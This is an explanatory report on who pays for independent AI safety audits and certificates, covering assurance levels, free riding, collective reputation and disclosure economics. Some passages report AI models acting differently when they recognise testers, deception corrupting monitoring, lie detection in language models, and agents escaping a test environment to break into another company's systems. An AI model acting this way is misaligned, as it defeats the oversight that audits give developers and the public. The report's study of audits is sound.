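# Paying for independent AI safety audits and certification

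## What an AI safety audit or certificate is, and who gains from it

An AI safety audit is an independent examination of an AI developer's safety claims about its models, and of the practices behind those claims, by people with access to non-public information. An AI safety certificate is a third party's statement that a model, or the firm that makes it, meets a stated standard. Both are recent. AI developers have mostly tested their own models, with some help from outside testers, and chosen how much to publish. On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their makers had not expected, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

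*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a light audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough kinds several million dollars a year, with "very high uncertainty" about these figures. The audited firm also gives up staff time and some secrecy. Other developers, customers, and anyone a dangerous model might harm get much of the benefit without paying for it. That is a reason to expect fewer audits than would be worth having, and to ask who else might pay.

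### Four terms and one model

Before OpenAI released its model Astra in 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, ran an *evaluation* of it. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. The tester usually gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and studies its responses. Such a test can show whether a particular version of Astra, prompted in a particular way, solved certain problems, but it cannot rule out that a more skilful user would get more out of the same model. Nor does it show whether OpenAI protects Astra from theft or follows its own rules about when to release a model.

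An *audit* covers those last matters. Suppose OpenAI states that a filter stops Astra from answering dangerous questions in biology, and that safety staff approved the launch. An auditor with inside access could switch the filter off to see which answers it was blocking, rerun some of OpenAI's own tests, read the record of the launch decision and question the people who made it. Brundage and colleagues call this checking of specific claims *verification*. By their definition, an audit also judges the company's practices against relevant standards.

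An accurate audit can still examine the wrong thing. The auditor may clear Astra while a riskier model runs only inside the company, or clear it in a configuration that OpenAI changes a week later. Or the auditor may inspect a well-defended public service while the model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could run without any filter) are poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, so they want auditors to examine the company as a whole.

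*Certification* reduces findings to a yes or no, usually shown by a mark. A certificate for Astra would spare a buyer from reading the audit report, but it could establish only what its standard requires, and buyers easily read too much into it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) warns against the common mistake of treating a certificate for a management system as a certificate for a product. A buyer might, for example, take proof that OpenAI has orderly procedures for handling risk as proof that Astra is safe. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that customers may treat a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the main risks fall outside what the assessor agreed to examine. Her argument doesn't depend on her own position, but she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in strict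 rules about who may do it.

AI is also poorly suited to certification for technical reasons. Unlike a toaster, an AI system changes after it is certified, because developers keep updating it in small steps. Its outputs are also probabilistic, and whoever trained the model may know little about the settings in which others use it.

*Accreditation* is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial. In older trades a national body grants it, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. It applies to the examiner, and a competent examiner can still misjudge Astra. The arrangements for the most advanced AI models are unsettled. Desai notes that the White House accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires. As Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains,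 California passed laws in September 2026 that require people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law to register and also create a voluntary government credential, though only the credential resembles accreditation.

### What present tests can and cannot show

Audits and certificates rely on evaluations, and the people who run them say the results may mean little outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that expanding a test from a model to a full system, and then to several systems acting together, introduces new sources of variation at each step.

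Evaluators also get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the schedule and ended up with four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models identical tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously. An effect of that size does not invalidate the tests. Detection is the greater worry, because older models sometimes wrote in their intermediate reasoning that they had recognised the person, and that sign is no longer visible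 in newer models.

Evaluation still has value. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve a long-term goal. The tests seem better at finding faults than at showing that there are none. This is a particular problem for certificates, because buyers will tend to read a certificate as a promise that the system has no faults.

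### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in what they can support, so readers need to know which kind they are looking at. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026. Its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's own claims.

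| Level | Access the auditor needs | What the audit would still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited; weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with its reasoning visible and safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Abilities that only expert prompting brings out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible now |
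| AAL-2, moderate; months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; computing records; full safety documentation; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
| AAL-3, high; several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine anything; all relevant staff; internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
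| AAL-4, very high; continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; several independent teams; inspections of buildings at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

What an auditor can honestly claim depends on the level of the audit. At AAL-1, the auditor might write that they found no evidence in three weeks of queries that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could state that the team reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Auditors try to catch a company that is lying only at AAL-3 and above.

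Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They regard AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, and their dates for both assume large investments soon. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) likened Level 1 to the outside testing that laboratories already use. That slightly overstates the laboratories' testing, since AAL-1 typically takes a few weeks and outside testers had only four business days with Astra. No one appears to have claimed an AAL-2 audit by late 2026. The access OpenAI gave outside assessors that November does not match any single level. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code and training data among the things they may see, but a researcher quoted in Boise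 State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of them can read the company's internal chat.

A developer may pay for its own AAL-2 audit, which might cost $1 million or more. At AAL-3, the payment must come from a source other than the audited company. Someone else must also pay for an audit able to detect deceit, which could cost several million dollars a year.

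### Who gains when one developer submits to an audit

OpenAI would itself gain from buying an AAL-2 audit that covered Astra. It might learn of a fault before it caused an incident, it would have evidence of care to show a court, and it could expect an easier time with insurers and with cautious buyers such as governments.

OpenAI's customers would gain too, because they could rely on one shared assessment instead of each investigating alone. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, and λ is the firm's dislike of risk. A hospital group might expect a return of $10 million from a system built on Astra, with a standard deviation of $6 million and a λ of 0.5. The system would then be worth $7 million to the group. If the audit justified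 lowering the standard deviation to $4 million, the value would rise to $8 million with no change in the expected return. On these invented figures, a single customer gains about as much as the low-end price of the audit, but OpenAI recovers that money only to the extent that it can charge customers for the gain.

An audit of one AI company can help or hurt its rivals. Buyers who cannot tell AI companies apart trust or distrust them together, and this shared trust is the industry's *collective reputation*. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island accident, which set back the whole nuclear industry, and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, which spread distrust across companies for years. An audit that catches a serious fault in Astra therefore protects Google and Meta from a loss of trust. But the same audit may win OpenAI a contract that Google wanted. The more the audit helps buyers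 tell the companies apart, the less rivals gain from it and the more they lose.

Later auditors can reuse methods that earlier auditors had to invent. The evaluation nonprofit METR, for example, publishes its procedures in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, including how to judge whether a developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.

People who never dealt with OpenAI also gain, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals might have attacked with Astra's help. If the gravest risks from AI are real, these people probably gain the most, but they have no contract through which to pay for it. The formula above also leaves them out, because E(X) includes only the investing firm's private return unless someone adds the harm to others.

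*Free riding* means taking a benefit that others pay for. A developer can do this without bad intent. It may think audits are valuable, see that a competitor has bought one, and reasonably decide to save the money. Brundage and colleagues worry that when only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the costs and the public remains exposed to those with the weakest safety practices.

### Which benefits a seller can fence off

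Free riding is possible only when people who don't pay cannot be excluded. Economists call something a *public good*, such as street lighting, when non-payers cannot be excluded and one party's use leaves no less for others. A *club good* can also serve many people at once, but non-payers can be kept out, as at a cinema with empty seats. An audit produces some things that are public goods and others that are club goods.

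Who gains from an audit report depends on how much of it is published. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full text to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators, and giving the public a summary. Any rival or customer can read the summary for free. The auditor could instead sell the report to subscribers, but then the people most at risk would learn nothing, and a subscriber could pass it on to others who hadn't paid.

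METR gives its evaluation procedures to everyone, but other testers keep their questions secret because a developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons administers its AILuminate safety test privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts to rotate in. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that, under another arrangement, Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The secrecy is meant to keep the test valid, but it also gives the tester something to charge for.

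A certification mark is the easiest of the three to withhold from those who don't pay. Its owner licenses it to firms that pay and pass, and can withdraw it from the rest. But the owner can withhold only the right to display the mark. A rival without it still benefits when the public is less worried, and the hospital's patients are just as safe whether or not anyone charges them. A mark is also worth paying for only if buyers avoid products that lack one, a condition that Brundage and colleagues draw from the testing of consumer goods. The owner can therefore collect money for the benefit that comes through customers' choices, but hardly any for the benefit that reaches everyone else.

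### Enough audits, and honest ones

Certification can be too scarce or dishonest, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. A law requiring every developer to hold a certificate would produce plenty of certificates, but it would also send developers looking for the most lenient certifier. A few scrupulous, unpaid nonprofits would produce trustworthy findings, but only about a handful of models.

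The problem with SecureBio's four days with Astra was mainly that they were too few. Other evaluators already face pressures on their honesty. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but NPR reports that it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. The disclosure is to METR's credit, and it suggests that refusing fees does not by itself make an evaluator independent, because access also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

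Honest findings may also fail to change a company's behaviour. Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers need other tools alongside them to change it. Brundage and colleagues think that when a company pays its auditor, it is not enough to make the fee independent of the verdict, since the auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable one. They called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that do not leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they examine.

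## Why certification can be underprovided: a model with numbers

A developer may gain enough from an audit to justify paying for it, even when its rivals share the benefit. A small example with invented figures shows when that happens. The units could be millions of dollars.

### Five developers and one audit

Suppose five firms develop advanced AI. An audit of any one of them costs 10 and raises the industry's profits by 20, because it makes buyers more willing to trust AI in general. Buyers can't tell the firms apart, so each firm gets an equal share of the gain, 4. The audit would leave the firms 10 better off in total, but the firm that orders it pays 10 to get 4, while the other four get 4 each for nothing. Each firm does better to let another firm pay, so no firm orders an audit.

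The firms could split the bill.

| Firms sharing the bill | Each pays | Each member's net gain | What a member has if it quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | −6.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 |

A group of three firms would pay for the audit and stay together, because the audit depends on every member. If one leaves, the other two would each have to pay 5 for a benefit of 4, so they cancel the audit and the firm that left loses its 4 as well. In a group of four or five, a member can leave knowing that the rest will still buy the audit. Larger groups therefore shrink to three, and the other two firms benefit without paying. The result is the same if each of the three buys its own audit and the benefits add up. Each member then pays 10 and gets 12, while the two firms outside the group get 12 without paying.

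Such a group is fragile. A free rider gains 4 and a member only 0.67, so all five firms may hold back, each hoping that three others will sign up. If the audit turns out to cost 13, splitting it three ways is no longer worthwhile, and a fourth firm has to join.

A firm has a better reason to pay if the audit makes buyers trust that firm in particular. Let e be the share of the 20 that goes only to the audited firm, while all five split the rest as before. The audited firm then receives

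20e + 4(1 − e)

and buys if this comes to at least 10, which means that e must be at least 0.375. At exactly that value the firm gets 7.5 from buyers who prefer it because of the audit and 2.5 from the general rise in trust. Each rival also gets 2.5 without paying. So a developer may buy an audit even though its rivals still ride free, provided that it keeps enough of the benefit for itself. A restricted mark, which only firms that pay and pass may display, is a way of raising e. A retailer that refuses to stock uncertified products raises it too.

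The threshold for e depends on how many firms share the general gain. With two developers, each gets 10 from an audit even when e is zero, so a developer that buys one just breaks even. With six, the number of companies whose executives signed the White House pledge in September 2026, e must reach 0.4, and with very many the threshold approaches 0.5. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, which keeps the threshold lower.

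Now suppose that a more thorough audit costs 30. It still brings the industry 20, and it also brings 30 to people who neither make nor buy AI, such as patients whose hospital escapes an attack. The audit is worth having because its total benefit of 50 exceeds its cost. But a firm that paid for it and kept the industry's entire gain (e = 1) would lose 10, as would all five firms together. So neither a fully exclusive mark nor an industry club can finance this audit. Either the people outside the industry have to contribute at least 10, or a law has to make the firms pay.

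Liability would be one such law. If courts made the developer pay for a third of the harm that the audit would have prevented, a firm with e equal to 1 would buy the audit. A firm with e equal to 0.375 gets 10 from the market, so it would buy the audit only if it had to pay for two thirds of that harm.

### Where shared trust comes from

The example assumes that buyers judge the five firms together. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen when buyers cannot see quality. Suppose half of all AI models are reliable and worth 100 to a buyer, half are worth 40, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A buyer will pay about 70 for any of them. If a reliable model costs 80 to supply, its developer loses money and withdraws it. Buyers who realise this will pay only 40 for the models that remain. An audit that identified the reliable models could keep them on sale.

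Buyers often overcome this kind of ignorance through experience, as they learn which brands let them down. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) argue in *AI as a Credence Good* that this often doesn't happen with AI. A legal answer can rest on an invented citation that the client never checks, and a program can work until an unusual case causes it to fail. Economists call a product a *credence good* when buyers struggle to judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs. Satisfied customers then do little to help the developer of a reliable model, since they may not know whether the model is reliable.

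The part about reputation comes from Jean Tirole's 1996 theory of collective reputation. In it, outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they judge a member partly by the group's past behavior. A firm with a good record in a distrusted industry gets little credit for it and so has less reason to maintain it. New firms can also suffer for the misconduct of firms that left long ago.

Experiments suggest that people do lump AI systems together. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 Americans read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a person. In one version the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. People who read that version thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, whether chatbot or human. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant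 a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. The assistant's misconduct still lowered opinions of all AIs when it was an AI, but did not lower opinions of all humans when it was a person.

Earlier research supports this. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with over 3,000 participants. In these experiments, an algorithm's mistakes in running a welfare programme damaged opinions of other algorithms more than a human official's mistakes damaged opinions of other officials. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a study by de Santana and others in which people who had used one poor algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones.

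This is decent evidence that AI has a collective reputation, but weak evidence about how much money that reputation is worth. Manoli and colleagues asked for opinions about invented assistants, not whether a fault at one company would stop anyone from buying from another. A hospital's purchasing department knows whose model it is buying and can ask for the audit report, so e is probably higher for sales to large organisations than to the public.

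### Certificates that few buyers understand

A mark raises e only among buyers who understand it. Zhang and colleagues build their model on this point. Two developers compete for the same users, and each chooses between an ordinary model and a more reliable one, which costs more to build and run and answers more slowly. A developer with the reliable model can buy a truthful certificate, and then both set their prices. If a fraction λ of users understand the certificate, reliability is worth v to each user, and the slower answers cost each user ℓ, then the average user thinks the reliable model better by

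Δ = λv − ℓ

although everyone who uses it enjoys the full v.

Suppose, using invented values, that a user gains 20 from a model's reliability and loses 2 from its slowness, and that each user of the reliable model costs its developer 3 more to serve. Suppose also that users are attached to their present developer by habit, strongly enough that each developer earns 5 (per head of the whole market) when both offer ordinary models. If a third of users understand the certificate, a developer that upgrades alone earns about 5.6 under the formulas of Zhang and colleagues. It would therefore spend at most 0.6 on building the better model and having it certified. If those costs are 3, neither developer builds the reliable model, even though users and developers together would gain about 7.9 before the costs. If every user understood the certificate, the developer would earn 11.25 and the upgrade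 would be profitable.

Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap, although nobody in it lies and the certificate is accurate. They conclude that standardised certificates help by raising λ, whereas liability works even when a developer's customers understand nothing, because it makes the unreliable model more expensive to sell.

Zhang and colleagues also find that two developers of equal quality have no reason to certify, because matching certificates would not change which one users prefer. This follows from the assumption that every user buys from one of the two, so greater trust cannot enlarge the market. The five-developer example instead assumes that trust enlarges the market and no developer loses a sale. The AI market is presumably somewhere between these two cases, but Zhang and colleagues' paper can't establish where, because it is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

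### What it costs to build the tests

Much of the price of an audit may go on designing the tests. If, in the example of the five developers, 8 of the 10 pays for designing a test and 2 for each use of it, a certifier with one customer must charge 10. With five customers its costs are 18, or 3.60 each, which is less than the 4 that each firm gains from its own audit. With four customers the price is 4 and the firms break even. With three it is 4.67, and none of them would buy. So the certifier needs at least four of the five developers as customers to cover its costs, and it has to design the test before it has any. If it then publishes the test, a competitor can copy it and charge 2, and the original certifier never recovers the 8 it spent on the design.

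The few published estimates for AI fit this pattern. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a light audit costs $300,000 or more, though they note that the cost may fall as more audits share the initial infrastructure. For comparison, *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality* (Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas, 2018) reports that accreditation costs an American health plan $30,000 to $100,000, including preparation, and lasts three years. An AI audit becomes outdated much sooner. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's governance and security once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of public models continuously.

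Other estimates are in units of access, data and computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes experiments with small neural networks trained to act as auditors. The researchers varied how far each auditor could see into a model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. To train an auditor to judge whether a model treats two groups alike, they first had to make 1,650 small models for it to learn from, which gives some idea of the work needed before the first audit.

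For the fairness task, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was fairly large, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. But when the auditor had to catch a developer who secretly answered a different question from the one asked, a larger budget couldn't make up for missing access. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes or no did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it made.

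Detecting lies by language models fell between these cases. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. With access to a single layer, it averaged 0.92 using only 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. A developer that wants to keep its model's internals secret can, to some extent, offer more data instead, but this raises the auditor's bill.

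The same experiments cast doubt on how far tests can be reused. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and for some kinds more access or data made them worse. A certifier that expects to build a test once and run it for years at almost no cost may have to keep rebuilding it. Goyal and colleagues used small auditors and note that better methods might do more with the same resources, so their figures are a guide to which resources can substitute for others but can't be converted into dollars.

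Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, regard tests as shared infrastructure. Developers, buyers, investors and regulators all rely on the scores, but typically nobody pays evaluators in proportion to the value the scores create. In October 2026 they published a simulation of this arrangement. Six fictional developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of consumers interact over 40 monthly rounds. Developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product. Consumers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the models' true abilities, which no participant can see. Language models decide for the developers, regulator and investors in some runs, and fixed rules do so in others.

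The researchers also simulated an evaluator that keeps its tests secret, which would give it something to sell. In the runs with language models, switching from fully public to fully private tests narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 tests and widened it on three. One of the three was a medical test whose private version gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the developers were good, and less for medical knowledge, at which they were worse. Scores rose although the models served medical users no better. Secrecy can therefore protect the certifier's income without making the certificate more informative.

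Dave and colleagues also tried an evaluator that sells extra attempts and early access to the developers it scores. The gap widened slightly in both runs with language models, but two runs are too few to draw any conclusion.

The simulation supports only indirectly the claim that certification can be underprovided. In its main runs, the evaluator exists from the start, and nobody has to decide whether to pay for it. The market grows by 3% a month whatever happens, so an incident at one developer cannot shrink demand for all of them. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

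### If buyers assume the worst of silent firms

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that would remove much of this worry if it applied to AI. Suppose that buyers would value the models of five developers at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 if they knew the quality of each. While every developer is silent, buyers pay the average, 60. If certificates are free, the best developer gets one and charges 100. Buyers now know that the other four average 50, so the developer worth 80 certifies as well. The average of the rest falls to 40, so the developer worth 60 certifies, and then the one worth 40. Only the worst stays silent, and buyers can tell that it is worth 20. Economists call this process *unravelling*. It needs no law or club, because a good firm loses money by staying silent.

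Charging for the certificate can stop the process partway. If it costs 25, the developers worth 100 and 80 still certify. The remaining three are worth 40 on average, so the one worth 60 would gain only 20 by certifying. That is less than the price, so it stays silent, as do the two worth less. Jovanovic and Verrecchia analysed this kind of costly disclosure in the early 1980s.

The auditor's fee is probably not what keeps the largest AI developers from getting certified. The argument also requires buyers to know that a firm without a certificate could have obtained one, and in AI they often can't. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that auditors lack shared standards and tools. Since no developer appears to have claimed even an AAL-2 audit, the absence of such a claim doesn't help buyers tell a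 careful firm from a careless one. Brundage and colleagues report that contracts for outside testing are usually confidential, and that some developers don't disclose who the testers were. A buyer can't tell whether a developer failed a test, never took one, or passed without disclosing it.

Outside investigators may get only limited access even after a serious incident. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

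Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This would help once an audit is under way, but it would not affect a company that never hires an auditor.

Developers must also know their own quality for their silence to reveal it. A firm that doesn't know how its models will behave may be silent because it hasn't checked, and it may prefer not to. Buyers have to understand what a certificate, or the lack of one, means. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Fishman and Hagerty that voluntary disclosure can fail when some customers don't understand it, and that compulsory disclosure can then leave people better off. They also cite work by Board showing that competition can weaken the incentive to disclose.

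Unravelling is therefore most likely for cheap, standard certificates in markets with professional buyers, once most suppliers have one. Even if it worked perfectly, it would lead firms to disclose only what buyers want to know. A hospital may refuse a model whose developer won't show how often it makes medical errors, but it has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. In the example where the audit costs 30, the audited firm would still lose 10 even if suspicious buyers pushed e to 1.

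### When a certificate takes sales from rivals

Jovanovic used the theory of disclosure to argue that there could be too much certification. The example of the five silent developers shows why. Before anyone certified, buyers paid each developer 60, or 300 in all. After two certified, buyers paid those two 100 and 80 and the other three 40 each, which is again 300. If firms can't change their quality and buyers buy the same amount either way, the 50 spent on the two certificates is wasted, because it only moved money from the silent firms to the certified ones.

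Competing firms may be unable to stop buying audits, even when the audits leave them all worse off. Suppose an audit costs 10 and creates no new trust, but moves sales worth 3 from each of four rivals to the audited firm. A firm that buys one gains 12 in sales. If all five firms buy one, each gains 12, loses 12 to its rivals and pays 10, for a net loss of 10. A firm that stopped buying would lose 12 instead, so they all keep paying.

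However, a little of this rivalry can overcome free riding. The first audit costs 10 and produces a general gain of 20, which all five firms share equally. If it also moves sales worth 6 from rivals to the audited firm, that firm gains 4 plus 6, which covers the cost, so it will buy the audit. Each rival gains 4 and loses 1.5, so it is also better off than with no audit. Firms buy too few audits when the buyer's own gain is below the cost but everyone's combined gain is above it, and too many when the reverse is true.

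Laboratory evidence supports the worry about waste. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025) studies two sellers whose profit depends on how far buyers rate one product above the other, so two equal certificates cancel out. In the experiments, sellers who could buy accurate certificates bought them more often than sellers offered unreliable ones, and earned less even when fees were excluded. When the products were of similar quality, accurate certificates revealed the similarity and competition drove prices down. Sellers of similar products therefore have a motive to prefer vague certificates, which threatens the honesty of certification more than the amount of it.

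The conditions that produce too much certification mostly don't hold for deep audits of AI developers. Hardly any such audits exist. Developers can change the quality of their models, and have fixed faults that outside testers found. People outside the market also gain from these audits, and their gain doesn't come from a rival's lost sales. The conditions fit cheap badges much better, since a developer might buy one mainly to win a contract from a competitor whose product is equally safe. An industry could easily have too many badges and too few deep audits.

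Firms could also certify too much by renewing certificates too often. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, a firm's quality changes over time, buyers can't see it, and a certificate reveals it only at the moment of issue. If buyers expect frequent renewal, they suspect that a firm that doesn't renew is hiding low quality, so firms keep renewing. In this "over-certification trap", as Marinovic and colleagues call it, the cost of renewal can consume the entire value of a good reputation and leave a high-quality firm worse off than if certificates did not exist. Cheaper certificates don't help much, because firms then renew more often.

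Their remedy is an industry standard that sets how long a certificate lasts. If the period is too short, fees use up the reward for quality, and if it is too long, a firm that has just passed can relax. Finding the right period is hard even in a field that changes slowly. When the body that certifies American medical specialists decided in 2014 to shorten its ten-year cycle to between two and five years, more than 20,000 doctors signed a petition to restore the old cycle. An AI developer may update a model many times in a year, and Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse, or drop to a lower level, whenever the model changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

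## Certification by sellers: department stores, app stores and AI model marketplaces

Shoppers who can't judge a product often rely on the shop that stocks it. A good department store inspects what it buys, so a coat it sells has in effect passed a test. Companies that sell access to AI models could certify them in the same way and pay for the work out of their sales. This is *distribution-tied certification*, in which whoever sells, hosts or lists a product tests it or requires someone else to. Economists in the 1980s explained why a shop might stop certifying products even though its customers value the service.

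### Why a careful shop may give up

Some manufacturers set a minimum price that shops must charge for their products, a practice called *resale price maintenance*. Marvel and McCafferty (1984), in *Resale Price Maintenance and Quality Certification*, proposed that manufacturers whose products needed no demonstration did this to buy certification of quality or style from reputable shops. The usual explanation, that customers would otherwise get a demonstration in one shop and buy from a cheaper one, did not cover those products.

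Overstreet (1983) illustrates the argument with two shops in *Resale Price Maintenance*, a staff report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer agency. The figures here are invented. Suppose a coat costs either shop $80 to buy and sell. A department store also spends $10,000 a season on choosing and checking the coat and expects to sell 1,000 of them, so it charges $90. A discounter checks nothing and charges $80. Some customers see the coat in the department store, conclude that it must be well made, and buy it from the discounter. If half of the department store's expected buyers do this, it has to recover the $10,000 from 500 coats and charge $100. The price gap doubles to $20, which sends more customers to the discounter.

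Even if the department store doesn't know where its customers went, it notices that the coat sells badly and stocks something else. The manufacturer can then sell only through the discounter, and customers can no longer rely on the department store's judgement. The manufacturer may go out of business or start making a cheaper coat. The discounter may also drop the coat if people wanted it only because the department store sold it. If the same thing happens across much of the department store's range, the store has less reason to maintain a reputation for careful buying.

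The argument applies only to benefits that customers can take away from a store without paying. Thick carpets and glamorous staff don't create the problem, because people who enjoy them have to shop at the store that provides them. The argument also applies mainly to products that are hard to judge. Overstreet thinks it is unlikely to apply to products that buyers can inspect or buy often, or to distinctive products that have long been on the market. He thinks it could plausibly apply to fashion, because a shop may know better than its customers what is about to be in style.

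### A minimum price, or fewer shops

A minimum price of $90 would remove the reason to leave the department store. It would also give the discounter an extra $10 on each coat, even though the discounter checks nothing. The manufacturer might accept this if the department store's approval increased sales enough.

The manufacturer could instead refuse to supply the discounter, but Marvel and McCafferty argue that it would still want a minimum price. Overstreet gives a possible reason. The approved shops may have different costs and some customers will compare prices, so one approved shop can undercut another that spends more on checking.

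A third possibility is to pay the department store directly for its work. Overstreet discusses such payments for demonstrations and advice, and notes that they may be harder to police than a minimum price. If the payment is for certification, the store could also take the money and approve the coat without looking at it. If the store earned its reward through sales instead, approving a bad coat would risk disappointing its own customers.

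Both a minimum price and a restricted list of shops weaken price competition, so customers may pay more. This does not necessarily leave them worse off. In *The Benefits of Resale Price Maintenance*, a presentation to the FTC, Marvel (2009) points out that prices also rise when better promotion or quality makes people willing to pay more. His test is whether the manufacturer sold more or less as a result, but he admits that it "may require an autopsy". His example is Salton, which popularised the George Foreman grill, faced a lawsuit from New York and other states over minimum prices and exclusive dealing, and later went bust. He asks whether this was a coincidence. It may well have been, since a company can fail for many reasons.

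### How often certification is the real reason

American law on minimum resale prices has changed several times. *Resale Price Maintenance No Longer a Per Se Antitrust Offense* (Rubin, 2007) explains that the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1911 and courts came to treat them as automatically illegal. Congress let states permit them between 1937 and 1975. In 2007 the Supreme Court decided that courts should weigh the good and bad effects in each case rather than treat minimum prices as automatically illegal. The 2007 case began when Leegin, a maker of leather goods, stopped supplying a shop called Kay's Kloset because it sold below Leegin's minimum prices. The Court cited Marvel and McCafferty's theory in its decision.

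What the theory describes can happen, but there is little evidence that it happens often. Overstreet looked at the 68 minimum-price cases the FTC resolved between July 1965 and the end of 1982. In 56 of them, the company agreed to stop when the FTC issued its complaint, so nobody had to establish why it had set a minimum price. A company that had hardly enforced its minimum price had the same reason to settle as one that had enforced it strictly. Overstreet also cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of American manufacturers used minimum-price contracts in any one year, even when most states allowed them. If discounters were destroying the value of careful shops everywhere, one would expect more manufacturers to have used these contracts.

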